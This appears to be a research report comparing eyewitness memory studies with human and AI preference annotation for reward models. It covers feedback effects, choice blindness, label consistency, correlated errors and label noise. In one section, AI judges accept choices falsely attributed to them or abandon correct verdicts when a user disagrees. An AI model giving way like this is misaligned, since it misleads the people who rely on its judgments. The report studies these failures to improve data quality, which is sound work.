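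Delay alone doesn't protect witnesses from the effects of feedback. In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, Wells, Olson and Charman (2003) tested 253 students who had all picked the wrong man. Praise given 48 hours later distorted their memories as much as praise given immediately, although the researchers had expected that students who waited would have formed their own view of how sure they were.

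Smalarz tested a fuller version of the early question. She had 240 students watch a man swap bags at an airport and then try to pick him from a lineup. Before giving any feedback, she filmed half of them answering a series of questions about their choice and their view of the man. Another 162 students then judged the witnesses' later testimony. The experiment couldn't show whether the early questions protected witnesses from the effect of praise, because this time praise didn't make it harder to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, even without the early questions.

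Smalarz also showed some of the judges the early films, but these judges were no better at telling which witnesses were right. The films did contain useful information, because experimenters who didn't know which witnesses were right had rated the early answers of accurate witnesses more highly. In Lebensfeld and Smalarz's experiment, most witnesses admitted under cross-examination that praise might have influenced some of what they remembered, but the 128 people who judged the testimony did no better when they saw the cross-examination.

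The early record is therefore worth keeping even if it neither protects the witness nor persuades a jury. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (Wright and Skagerberg, 2007) reports a British study in which 134 witnesses to real crimes answered questions before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect. The earlier answers distinguished those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler. A jury that hears both an early and a late statement must decide how to weigh them, but an AI developer can use the confidence an annotator stated first and ignore anything stated after feedback.

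### Witnesses who compare notes

Other witnesses can also supply feedback. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Luus and Gary Wells, pairs of people saw a staged theft and separately picked a man from a lineup that didn't include the thief. Those who heard that their partner had picked the same man became more confident, even though he wasn't the thief.

Discussion can also add details to a witness's account that the witness never saw. In 2003 Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed the two people in each pair the same event filmed from different angles. Each version contained details that the other did not, but the partners believed they had seen the same film. Some pairs discussed the film before describing it individually, and 71% of the people in those pairs reported at least one detail that they could have learned only from their partner.

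These borrowed details were true, since the partner had seen them. But a court may wrongly treat the two reports as independent when they come from one observation. Suppose one hesitant identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, as it did in the large laboratory study. Two independent identifications would multiply them by 16, but if the second witness only repeats the first, the correct multiplier is still 4.

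People rely on others more when they trust their own memory less. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* (Rechdan, Sauer and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which pairs of people looked at some pictures for the same length of time and then discussed them. Those who believed their partner had looked for longer were more likely to adopt the partner's mistakes.

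### Why a second lineup proves less

Police sometimes show a witness the same suspect twice, first in photographs and then in person, as they did with Thompson. Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) argue against this in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* because the first test changes the memory. After seeing a lineup, the witness remembers the suspect's face from the lineup and perhaps also from the crime. At the second test the face seems familiar, and the witness can easily be wrong about why. Identifying the suspect in court is another such test, and by then even witnesses who were unsure at first are usually confident.

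In the signal model, a witness with a criterion of 1.5 has about a 6% chance of picking an innocent suspect from a fair six-person lineup. If an earlier lineup strengthened the signal from the suspect's face by one standard deviation and left the new fillers' signals unchanged, that chance would rise to 27%, even though the witness had learned nothing new about the crime. The one-standard-deviation increase is made up for illustration, but experiments have found the same kind of bias.

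*The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) reviews several studies of repeated identification. In one, witnesses picked the culprit from a second lineup 76% of the time when all the fillers were new, but 42% of the time when one filler had also appeared in the first lineup. In another, 88% of the witnesses who had identified a man in a showup chose him again from a lineup, whether or not he was the culprit. They may have recognised him from the showup, wanted to appear consistent, or taken his return as a sign that the police suspected him.

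Lin and colleagues tried to remove the unequal familiarity by repeating the whole lineup, fillers included. They tested 591 people twice, three days apart, and another 883 people one or five days apart. The first lineup still influenced the second through familiarity and people's commitment to their earlier choice. But highly confident identifications were highly accurate on both tests.

Repetition doesn't always raise confidence. Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that witnesses who picked the same suspect from two lineups were no more confident the second time, even though errors from the first lineup often carried over. Ryan Godfrey and Steven Clark did find that confidence rose between a showup and a later lineup. Repeated questions about an event can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. John Shaw and Kimberley McClure found this in 1996 when they questioned students several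 times about an interruption to a class. In Thompson's case, the officers' remarks probably explain her certainty better than the second lineup alone, although that lineup gave them another chance to reassure her.

### Teaching an annotator a rule

Police can simply give witnesses no feedback, because an officer can't teach a witness what the culprit looked like. Withholding feedback from annotators would deprive them of a chance to learn. An annotator who wrongly accepts an emissions figure can learn which definition it violated and apply that definition to the next table. Annotators in the emissions experiment had much to learn, since they missed most such errors.

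Feedback can teach the wrong lesson, however. In 2010, John Le, Andy Edmonds and colleagues tested this with paid online workers who rated how well search results matched a query. The workers saw their mistakes on training items, and the researchers varied how often each rating was the correct answer in training. Both individual workers and majority votes were most accurate when each rating was correct equally often. Workers in the other groups had probably learned which answer to expect as well as how to judge a result.

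This mistake is easy to make with preference labels. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the training pairs, an annotator who always chooses the longer one will be told "correct" 80% of the time. The designer can balance the training pairs for length, as with gold questions, and give a reason with each correction. "A is worse because it gives ten times the safe dose" is harder to misread as advice about length. The experiment with search results supports balancing the pairs, but the idea that giving reasons helps is this report's suggestion.

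Feedback can't correct an error on a question of taste. If a supervisor tells annotators that they should have preferred the rhyming poem, the next batch will probably show more agreement, because the annotators have learned what the supervisor likes. A developer may legitimately want this, for example to teach a house style. But the labels then record how well people apply the style, so the developer can't use them as evidence of what readers prefer.

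Another drawback of giving annotators feedback on gold questions is that it reveals which questions were gold. A designer can avoid this by using one set of gold questions for teaching and another, without feedback, for measurement. If praise affects annotators as it affects witnesses, it will also raise their confidence most where they guessed. The software should therefore record their confidence before it shows a result.

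Feedback about overall performance may do less harm than praise for a particular answer. Rechdan and colleagues told people they had done well or badly compared with others on a practice memory task about a film, then asked them new questions about the same film. The feedback had no significant effect on confidence, accuracy or detail. With 90 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and earlier research had found that favourable comparisons raised confidence. Still, a weekly score seems safer than a green tick after every label, and a designer could test both on annotators.

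### Showing annotators what others chose

Some annotation tools could show how earlier annotators labelled an item. The message in Bell and colleagues' experiment gave similar information, but only after participants had chosen. Seeing such information before choosing can change the choice itself. In an experiment that Rechdan and colleagues describe, people took a memory test on a story while looking at invented tallies of how six others had answered. On a later test they tended to give the supposed majority's answers, especially for details that were hard to remember, even when told to ignore the tallies.

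The same influence appears when people rate something they can see. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a website where users voted comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen new comments one false upvote. The next person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up, and final scores were 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. The users were not annotators, but their task was much like rating a chatbot's answer.

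These results are good reasons to hide other people's labels until an annotator has saved their own. Afterwards, seeing that four out of five colleagues disagreed could prompt the annotator to reread the answer and find a real mistake. As with a model's pre-label, the designer should keep both the original label and any revised one.

### Meetings about disputed labels

When annotators disagree, a project may ask them to discuss the item and settle on one label, which practitioners call adjudication. The research on witnesses suggests this is risky, but discussion improved accuracy in an experiment with paid online workers. Quanze Chen, Jonathan Bragg and colleagues reported in 2019 on *Cicero*, a system in which workers first answered alone and then argued in writing with someone who had answered differently. When workers had to decide which facts a sentence expressed, discussion raised average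 accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. On a task based on a word game, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

Annotators can check what a colleague tells them, which explains much of the contrast with Gabbert's witnesses, who couldn't watch the crime again when a partner mentioned a detail. If a colleague says that paragraph three gives the wrong dose, the annotator can read that paragraph. Discussion should therefore help most when annotators can check the argument against something on the screen or in a reliable reference.

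Two people who disagree about a poem may have no fact they can check to settle it. Suppose three annotators prefer poem A and two prefer poem B, and after a meeting all five vote for A. If a developer trains a reward model on the five final votes, it will learn to predict that nearly everyone prefers A, although only 60% did before the meeting. Some annotators may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the developer can't tell from the final votes how many simply gave in.

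The designer can keep the benefit of discussion by recording everyone's label and reasons beforehand and asking for a second, private vote afterwards. People defer to a partner they think has seen more, so hiding which annotator is senior may also help. Gold questions among the disputed items would show whether discussion corrects more labels than it spoils. Chen, Bragg and colleagues tested discussion after a recorded answer, while the private vote and hidden seniority are adapted from research on witnesses.

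### Asking the same annotator again

A test-once rule for annotators would remove one of the few ways to check labels that have no correct answer. Someone who prefers A on Monday and B on Friday may have no settled preference, and a developer can discover this only by asking twice. But memory of the first choice can hide such reversals. Let *r* be the share of choices that the annotator would reverse with no memory of the first answer, and *m* the share that the annotator remembers and repeats:

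observed reversals = (1 − *m*) × *r*

Suppose an annotator who had forgotten the items would change 20% of their choices the second time. If the annotator remembers half the items and repeats those choices, only 10% of the choices will change. A developer who doubles the percentage of changed choices to estimate how often the annotator guessed would then get 20% instead of 40%.

A longer delay should reduce *m*. In Godfrey and Clark's research, witnesses mostly repeated their decision after 30 minutes but switched more often after a week. Lin and colleagues still found commitment to earlier choices after delays of one to five days, so repeating an item later the same afternoon is probably too soon. The designer can also swap the positions of the two answers, so that remembering a choice of the left one doesn't help. But people may change their minds for good reasons over a long delay, so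 a reversal after three months isn't necessarily careless.

When annotators see the same pair of answers again, both answers should be about equally familiar, as the faces were in Lin and colleagues' repeated lineups. Familiarity is more likely to affect the judgment when a project compares one standard answer with a series of new ones. An annotator who has seen the standard answer ten times is like a witness who has already seen the suspect but none of the fillers. Familiarity can also make a claim seem truer. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, students rated statements as more likely to be true when they had seen them in earlier sessions. A developer who reuses the same answers to check whether annotators' standards drift should therefore show each answer to different people over time.

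Annotators can also take a hint from which items are sent back. If they learn that only disputed labels return, they may change an answer because they assume it was wrong, much as a witness may read a suspect's second appearance as a message from the police. Mixing in undisputed labels would make an item's return less informative and show how often annotators change answers that nobody disputed. These precautions are analogies from lineup research, and a designer could test the mixing of labels by telling half the annotators why an item had come back.

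## Do people notice when a recorded choice is not their own?

Annotators reviewing an old label usually assume it is the one they gave, just as a witness preparing to testify assumes that the photograph in the police file is the one they picked. Psychologists have tested this assumption by secretly changing the record. They found that people often accept a choice they never made and even explain why they made it, an effect called choice blindness. This matters for annotation because developers sometimes ask annotators to justify their labels, and may take a sensible reason as proof that the label is sound.

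### The wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

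People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They noticed slightly more when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Even people with unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. The overall figure was at most 26% when it included swaps that people mentioned only in an interview afterwards.

Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much detail, feeling and certainty as their real ones. Some people described the face they had been handed. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman who replaced her, and a listener who didn't know about the swap could not have caught the mistake. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. One person holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile, a mistake the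 same listener could have caught.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists later experiments in which people did not notice swaps in their consumer preferences, moral decisions and symptom reports.

### Witnesses who defend the wrong pick

*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) describes an experiment in which people watched films of mock crimes and picked faces from lineups. Two days later they explained their picks, but the researchers had swapped some of the chosen faces for others from the same lineup. People noticed 32% of these swaps at once and another 29% only when questioned at the end. In a different experiment, witnesses who missed a swap tended to shift their choice towards the substituted face when they took the test again.

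*Self-delivered misinformation* reports a similar change in witnesses' memories of an event. The researchers altered witnesses' answers, and those who accepted the altered versions later changed their accounts to match. By explaining answers they hadn't given, these witnesses supplied themselves with misleading details, which they had good reason to trust because the explanations were their own.

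Sagana and colleagues tested whether a warning would help people notice altered choices. They showed 119 students four films of minor crimes and asked them to identify each perpetrator. Two days later the students explained their decisions to an imaginary judge, but the researchers had changed two of the four results. Before explaining, one group read a warning that procedural errors can occur in identifications. Two groups read a warning afterward, and a fourth read none.

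The students noticed 18.9% of the changes at once and 60.9% by the end of a questionnaire, which eventually told them that some participants had seen altered results. The paper's odds imply that students warned beforehand noticed about 31% at once, compared with 19% for those never warned and 14% for each of the two groups warned later. The early warning made no difference to the total noticed by the end. It is also uncertain whether the warning helped students notice changes sooner, because the early-warned group did significantly better than only two of the other three groups, even though none of those three had read a warning when they explained their choices. If it did help, that would be useful, because police could correct a mistake before it affected other evidence.

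Some changes are easier to notice than others. In an earlier field study, witnesses missed 71–82% of the changes when the record replaced the face they had picked with another, but only 12–18% when they had picked nobody and the record named somebody. By analogy, an annotator who voted "both are bad" should be more likely to notice a record of "A is better" than one who chose B.

The students' confidence also fell from 69% to 44% when their recorded choice had been changed, compared with 71% to 66% when the record was correct. Many of them may have sensed that something was wrong without saying so.

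### Did they fail to notice, or keep quiet?

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that people notice many swaps but don't mention them. The researchers asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer. On eight of the 30 trials, the screen then showed the rejected picture for five seconds before the person explained the choice.

People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked people to mark the altered trials on a sheet showing all the pairs. Between their objections and the sheet, people identified 92% of the swaps. The ten participants who had never objected still marked nearly seven of their eight swaps on average. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most people who had objected to only some swaps said they had sometimes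 assumed that they pressed the wrong key. One participant exclaimed in surprise at the first two swaps but still gave reasons for choosing those pictures.

The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for correct ones, whether or not the person objected. This is good evidence that people detected the swaps at some level, though not necessarily consciously. The sheet may also have exaggerated how much people had noticed, because someone who sees both pictures again can work out which one they must have preferred and infer a swap they missed at the time.

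When the researchers repeated the experiment with black-and-white faces and 23 new participants, people marked only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, compared with 83% for the colour photographs. Faces are harder to remember, so some of the blindness in the 2005 experiment was probably genuine. But some participants may have noticed the card trick and been reluctant to accuse the experimenter.

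An annotator's failure to object to a stored label is weak evidence that the label is right. Review software could tell annotators that records sometimes contain errors and give them a button marked "This was not my answer". The suggestion is based on these experiments, which studied other kinds of choices, but a designer could test it on annotators by inserting a few false records.

### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

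Wu (2026) ran such a test on preference labels in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, a new page showed one answer under a heading that said they had chosen it as better, and asked them to explain why. For each person, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. The pages didn't identify the answer as A or B or show the other one.

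The annotators pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. AI models then sorted the written reasons by which answer they described, and Wu had the results checked by hand.

| What the annotator wrote after a swap | Trials | What a checker with only the false record could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| This is not the answer I chose | 18 (9%) | The record may be wrong |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | The reasons don't match the record |
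| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 42 (21%) | The record looks well supported |
| Comments too vague to fit either answer | 71 (35.5%) | Nothing |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The annotator chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then displayed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet and outshines everything in the night sky except the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing its claim about brightness.

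Annotators whose reasons fitted their original choice may have remembered that choice well but not read the page closely enough to see the swap. Others probably noticed the swap but did not report it, as in Grassi and colleagues' experiment. Eleven annotators reported at least one swap during the task, and another nine reported none but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Ordinary annotation software saves the annotator's click without swapping the answers. The original choice may also have been sound. The annotator who preferred the explanation about Venus chose the better answer, and their later praise for the other one would not have changed the saved label.

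The sample was small, and the 95% interval for unreported swaps, 86% to 94%, was calculated as if four trials by the same person came from four people. Professional tools often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice. Having to write a reason could also have changed how carefully people read. Wu also corrupted labels on purpose to test the effect on reward models, but that experiment doesn't depend on whether annotators notice swaps.

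The experiment tests whether written reasons can validate a label. All 200 records were false, and a careful checker could have used the reasons to question 87 of them, but 42 came with reasons that seemed to confirm them. Vague praise is very weak evidence for or against a label. To judge how strongly a matching reason supports a label, a developer would also need to know how often annotators write one when the record is correct.

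Accidental errors sometimes corrupt stored preferences. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. If a similar bug affected human labels, annotators might not notice it when reviewing their old choices, so a developer should keep the original clicks and compare the final dataset with them.

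### Do AI judges do better?

Wu also tested fifteen AI models as judges on 200 pairs of answers. In each conversation, the judge first chose an answer and gave reasons. Wu then calmly attributed the opposite choice to the judge and asked it to explain.

Nine of the judges accepted the false attribution no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. This test was easier than the one the annotators faced, because the judge's first reply was still part of the conversation. When Wu removed the reasons from that reply and left only the choice, four judges accepted significantly more false attributions. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six other judges still rejected nearly all of them.

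In another test, the second message named the judge's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median judge gave way 91.4% of the time, based on thirteen judges because a programming error spoiled the test for the other two. So most of the judges could identify their own choice and still abandoned it when a user disagreed. This is more like an officer steering a witness than like choice blindness.

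Wu also reports that judges accepted false attributions more readily when their preference was weak. But the study counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, which doesn't measure how strongly the judge favoured an answer. The fifteen models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are older than the leading models of late 2026, so these percentages may not apply to current judges. A developer can avoid the problem by asking for each verdict in a new conversation that contains nobody else's opinion, the counterpart of a blind lineup.

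### Labels with no preference behind them

People may also miss a swapped choice because they never much preferred either option. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels express no preference and that others express one the annotator made up on the spot. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave months later. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Other people form an opinion while answering, and the question's wording influences it. For example, people choose differently about a treatment when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

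Ghafouri and colleagues propose several tests of whether a label reflects a stable preference. A designer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, or show the same two answers in the opposite order. For each test, the score is

consistency = items that get the same answer both times / items tested

Guessing between two answers gives a score of about 0.5. The researchers suggest counting two ratings out of 100 as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other.

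The researchers looked for inconsistent repeat ratings in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as expressing no preference, mainly because they couldn't see what preference anyone would have about such an exchange. They classified another 14 as preferences made up on the spot. In one of these, a person was rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and gave it 87 and then 54. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. These categories are the researchers' interpretations of the content. Since they examined only contradictory ratings, we can't use the 25 cases to estimate how many labels in general lack a preference.

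The researchers studied rewording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing. But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and one pair is debatable. Both requests in that pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one ruled out exploiting them, so an annotator could reasonably rate the other as more harmful.

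### What dropping inconsistent annotators does

The researchers found that removing the less consistent half of the annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

In the appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the consistent half of annotators voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. If the 18.6% covers both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and dropping only the inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of the verdicts.

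"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning here from the one in the repetition test. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance of random groups of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences, can also come from an annotator whose ratings are stable. Suppose someone rates five prompts about privacy at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the prompts range from mild to severe, and would give the same ratings next week. The variance is 1,000. If random groups of this person's ratings also have an average variance of 1,000, the ratio is 1. Someone who rated all five prompts at 90 would get a ratio of 0.

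This could help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful. Some of these annotators may have had firmer views, while others may have made fewer distinctions. The choice of annotators therefore affects the verdicts, but the result doesn't show that the consistent half was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

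Even a true reversal can reflect honest indecision. An annotator who sees good arguments on both sides may choose A three times out of four, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. Dropping such annotators would leave the decision to those with firm opinions, who aren't necessarily better judges. The researchers respond that a reward model shouldn't learn from reversals caused by wording or position. If an annotator switches whenever the answers swap positions, the label reflects the layout, but an annotator who wavers when nothing has changed may find the two answers equally good.

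Consistent labels aren't necessarily good ones. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means "informative" will pass every repetition test while answering a different question from a colleague who thinks it means "supportive". To discover such differences, a designer has to ask annotators how they understand the word.

The basic test is to repeat some items and check whether annotators give the same answers, though they may remember their first ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats give only a rough score. If an annotator gives the same answer on 16 of them, they score 0.80, but their long-run consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92. That is precise enough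 to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

### Video recordings and reading logs

A false record of a choice does little harm if someone can check it against what happened. If a police file names number 3 but the witness pointed to number 5, a video of the lineup will reveal the error even if the witness has come to believe the file. A log of every click can reveal the same kind of error in an annotator's recorded label.

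de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, collected such reading logs from 300 people, who compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The software blurred all the text except the words under the mouse pointer, so it could record which words each person uncovered and for how long.

In 54% of trials, people reread some of the text. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the rejected answer in 25%. They also skipped an average of 22 words in the rejected answer and 16 in the chosen one, mostly towards the end. An annotator who stops early may miss a serious error in the last paragraph, or may already have seen enough to reject the answer.

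Agreement was higher among annotators who reread something and lower among those who went back and forth between the two answers. Annotators who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The share of words that people uncovered had no clear relation to agreement. These findings are correlations, and the researchers had no independent record of which answer was better. The annotators as a group favoured neither the left nor the right answer, though individual preferences for opposite sides could have cancelled out.

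The table compares what a developer or a court could verify from each record. The comparison is an analogy and assumes that the camera shows both the officer and the witness.

| Question | Video of a lineup | Log of clicks and reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person make the recorded choice? | Yes | Yes, if the software keeps the original click |
| Did anyone hint at the answer? | Yes, for hints during the lineup | Only if the hint appeared in the software |
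| Which options did the person examine? | Roughly | Yes, down to single words |
| How long did the person hesitate? | Yes | Yes, though a pause may be a coffee break |
| Did the person remember or understand what they saw? | No | No |
| Was the choice correct? | No | No |

A video can show an officer's smile, as Charman and Quiroz's films did, but it can't show that the witness saw a newspaper photograph the week before. A log would likewise miss an email from a manager telling annotators which model the client hopes will win. Smalarz found that a recording also may not help people judge a witness's accuracy.

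Logging what annotators read also changes the task. Some people in de Langis and colleagues' pilot study complained that uncovering text with the mouse slowed them down, and the researchers advise paying annotators for the extra time. A designer could use the blurred display for a small sample of items and record only clicks for the rest.

Reading logs could also help explain Wu's results. A designer could repeat the swaps with the text blurred until annotators uncover it, both before the choice and on the page that asks for reasons. Annotators who missed a swap without uncovering the displayed answer must have explained their choice from memory. If they read the whole rejected answer and then praised it, inattention would be a much less likely explanation.

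## Do errors cancel out when many judgments train a model?

A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so annotators' mistakes should mostly cancel out if they point in different directions. Mistakes that many annotators share don't cancel out, and RLHF can amplify them. If most mistakes did cancel out, developers could skip many of the precautions that police need, and this is the best argument against borrowing procedures from eyewitness research.

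### When a crowd is more accurate than its members

Developers can pool judgments in two ways. They can ask several people about the same pair of answers and keep the majority's choice. Or they can collect one label per pair and let the reward model find what thousands of labels on different pairs have in common.

Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of five is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25, 98%. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) builds on a 2016 proof that, under certain conditions, the error rate of pooled labels falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025), Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues worked out how noisy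 annotators can be before a simple majority vote stops being the best way to combine their labels.

Annotators who read the same instructions and the same persuasive answer may well make the same mistake. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. For *n* judges who are each right with probability *p*, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right:

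variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Independent judges would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges whose votes would vary as much:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Judges | Effective number, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
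| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent judgments never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.1, a developer therefore gains little by paying for 1,000 judgments instead of 100.

Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). The paper illustrates its possible effect with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 who share an employer and working conditions. If the correlation within each group were 0.1, the 1,000 annotators would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

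*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models used as judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, much as witnesses tend to pick the filler who looks most like the culprit. Weaker models would lower the vote's accuracy even if their errors were independent, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model. A developer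 needs an answer key to find out which model is best.

### Errors that survive any vote

The effective number measures how much the vote varies, not whether the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves how majorities behave in very large groups whose members respond to a shared circumstance, such as a misleading detail in the question. If each member is still more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes reliable as the group grows, even though the errors are correlated. If the circumstance makes each member more likely to be wrong, the majority settles on the wrong answer.

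In this invented example, annotators are right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs. On one pair in ten, the worse answer is so convincing that only 30% of them pick the better one.

| Annotators per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 86% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 2% | 90% |

Pooling annotators' judgments improves labels overall but makes them worse on misleading pairs, where the share of correct labels falls from nearly a third with one annotator per pair to almost none with 25. The near-unanimous votes on those pairs also look like strong evidence, just as the agreement of five mistaken witnesses did to the jury that convicted Kirk Bloodsworth.

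Annotators can also share a standard that is too lenient. *Averaging Bias* (2026) models a person who checks whether an answer is faithful to its source. The answer should pass only if all of its parts hold, but this person passes it if enough of them do. If every annotator passes answers with at least eight sound statements out of ten, they will all pass one with nine sound statements and one invented statement. In lineup terms, all the annotators have set their criterion too low, and recruiting more of them won't raise it.

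The same is true when a reward model pools single labels on many pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate the result when a fraction *f* of labels come from annotators whose preference for some kind of answer has shifted by δ:

average shift = *f* × δ

If a bias affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing one of two equally good answers by 15 percentage points in those labels, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. The increase depends on the share of labels affected and the size of the bias, not on the number of annotators or the correlation between them. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of this biased average more precise.

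A developer may not notice the bias, because the usual test of a reward model is how well it predicts labels that were left out of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same annotators, they contain the same bias. A reward model that has learned the bias will therefore score better on the test than one that has not.

### Reversing labels on purpose

To test how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs from the public Anthropic dataset. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on these pairs, the small DeBERTa and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, and tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

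A reward model's margin is the average amount by which it scores the preferred answer above the other. DeBERTa's margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's did when about 33% were. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed little. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

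The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. If a share *p* of annotators prefer answer A and random errors reverse a share *s* of the labels, the share of labels that favour A is

(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × (1 − *p*)

When 75% prefer A, its score should be 1.1 points higher. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, only 60% favour A and its lead shrinks to 0.4 points. Random errors cancel out in the sense that A still leads, and accuracy doesn't change, as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

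A smaller margin isn't harmful in itself, since a developer can rescale the scores, but Wu found other signs of damage. DeBERTa trained with 10% of the labels reversed ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, it ranked 20% differently. Some of these differences would probably appear between any two training runs. The correlation between scores and length also rose from .16 to .29 with 30% of the labels reversed.

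Wu then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed, making them no better than coin flips, the model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers no higher than random ones. But the corrupted model's own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

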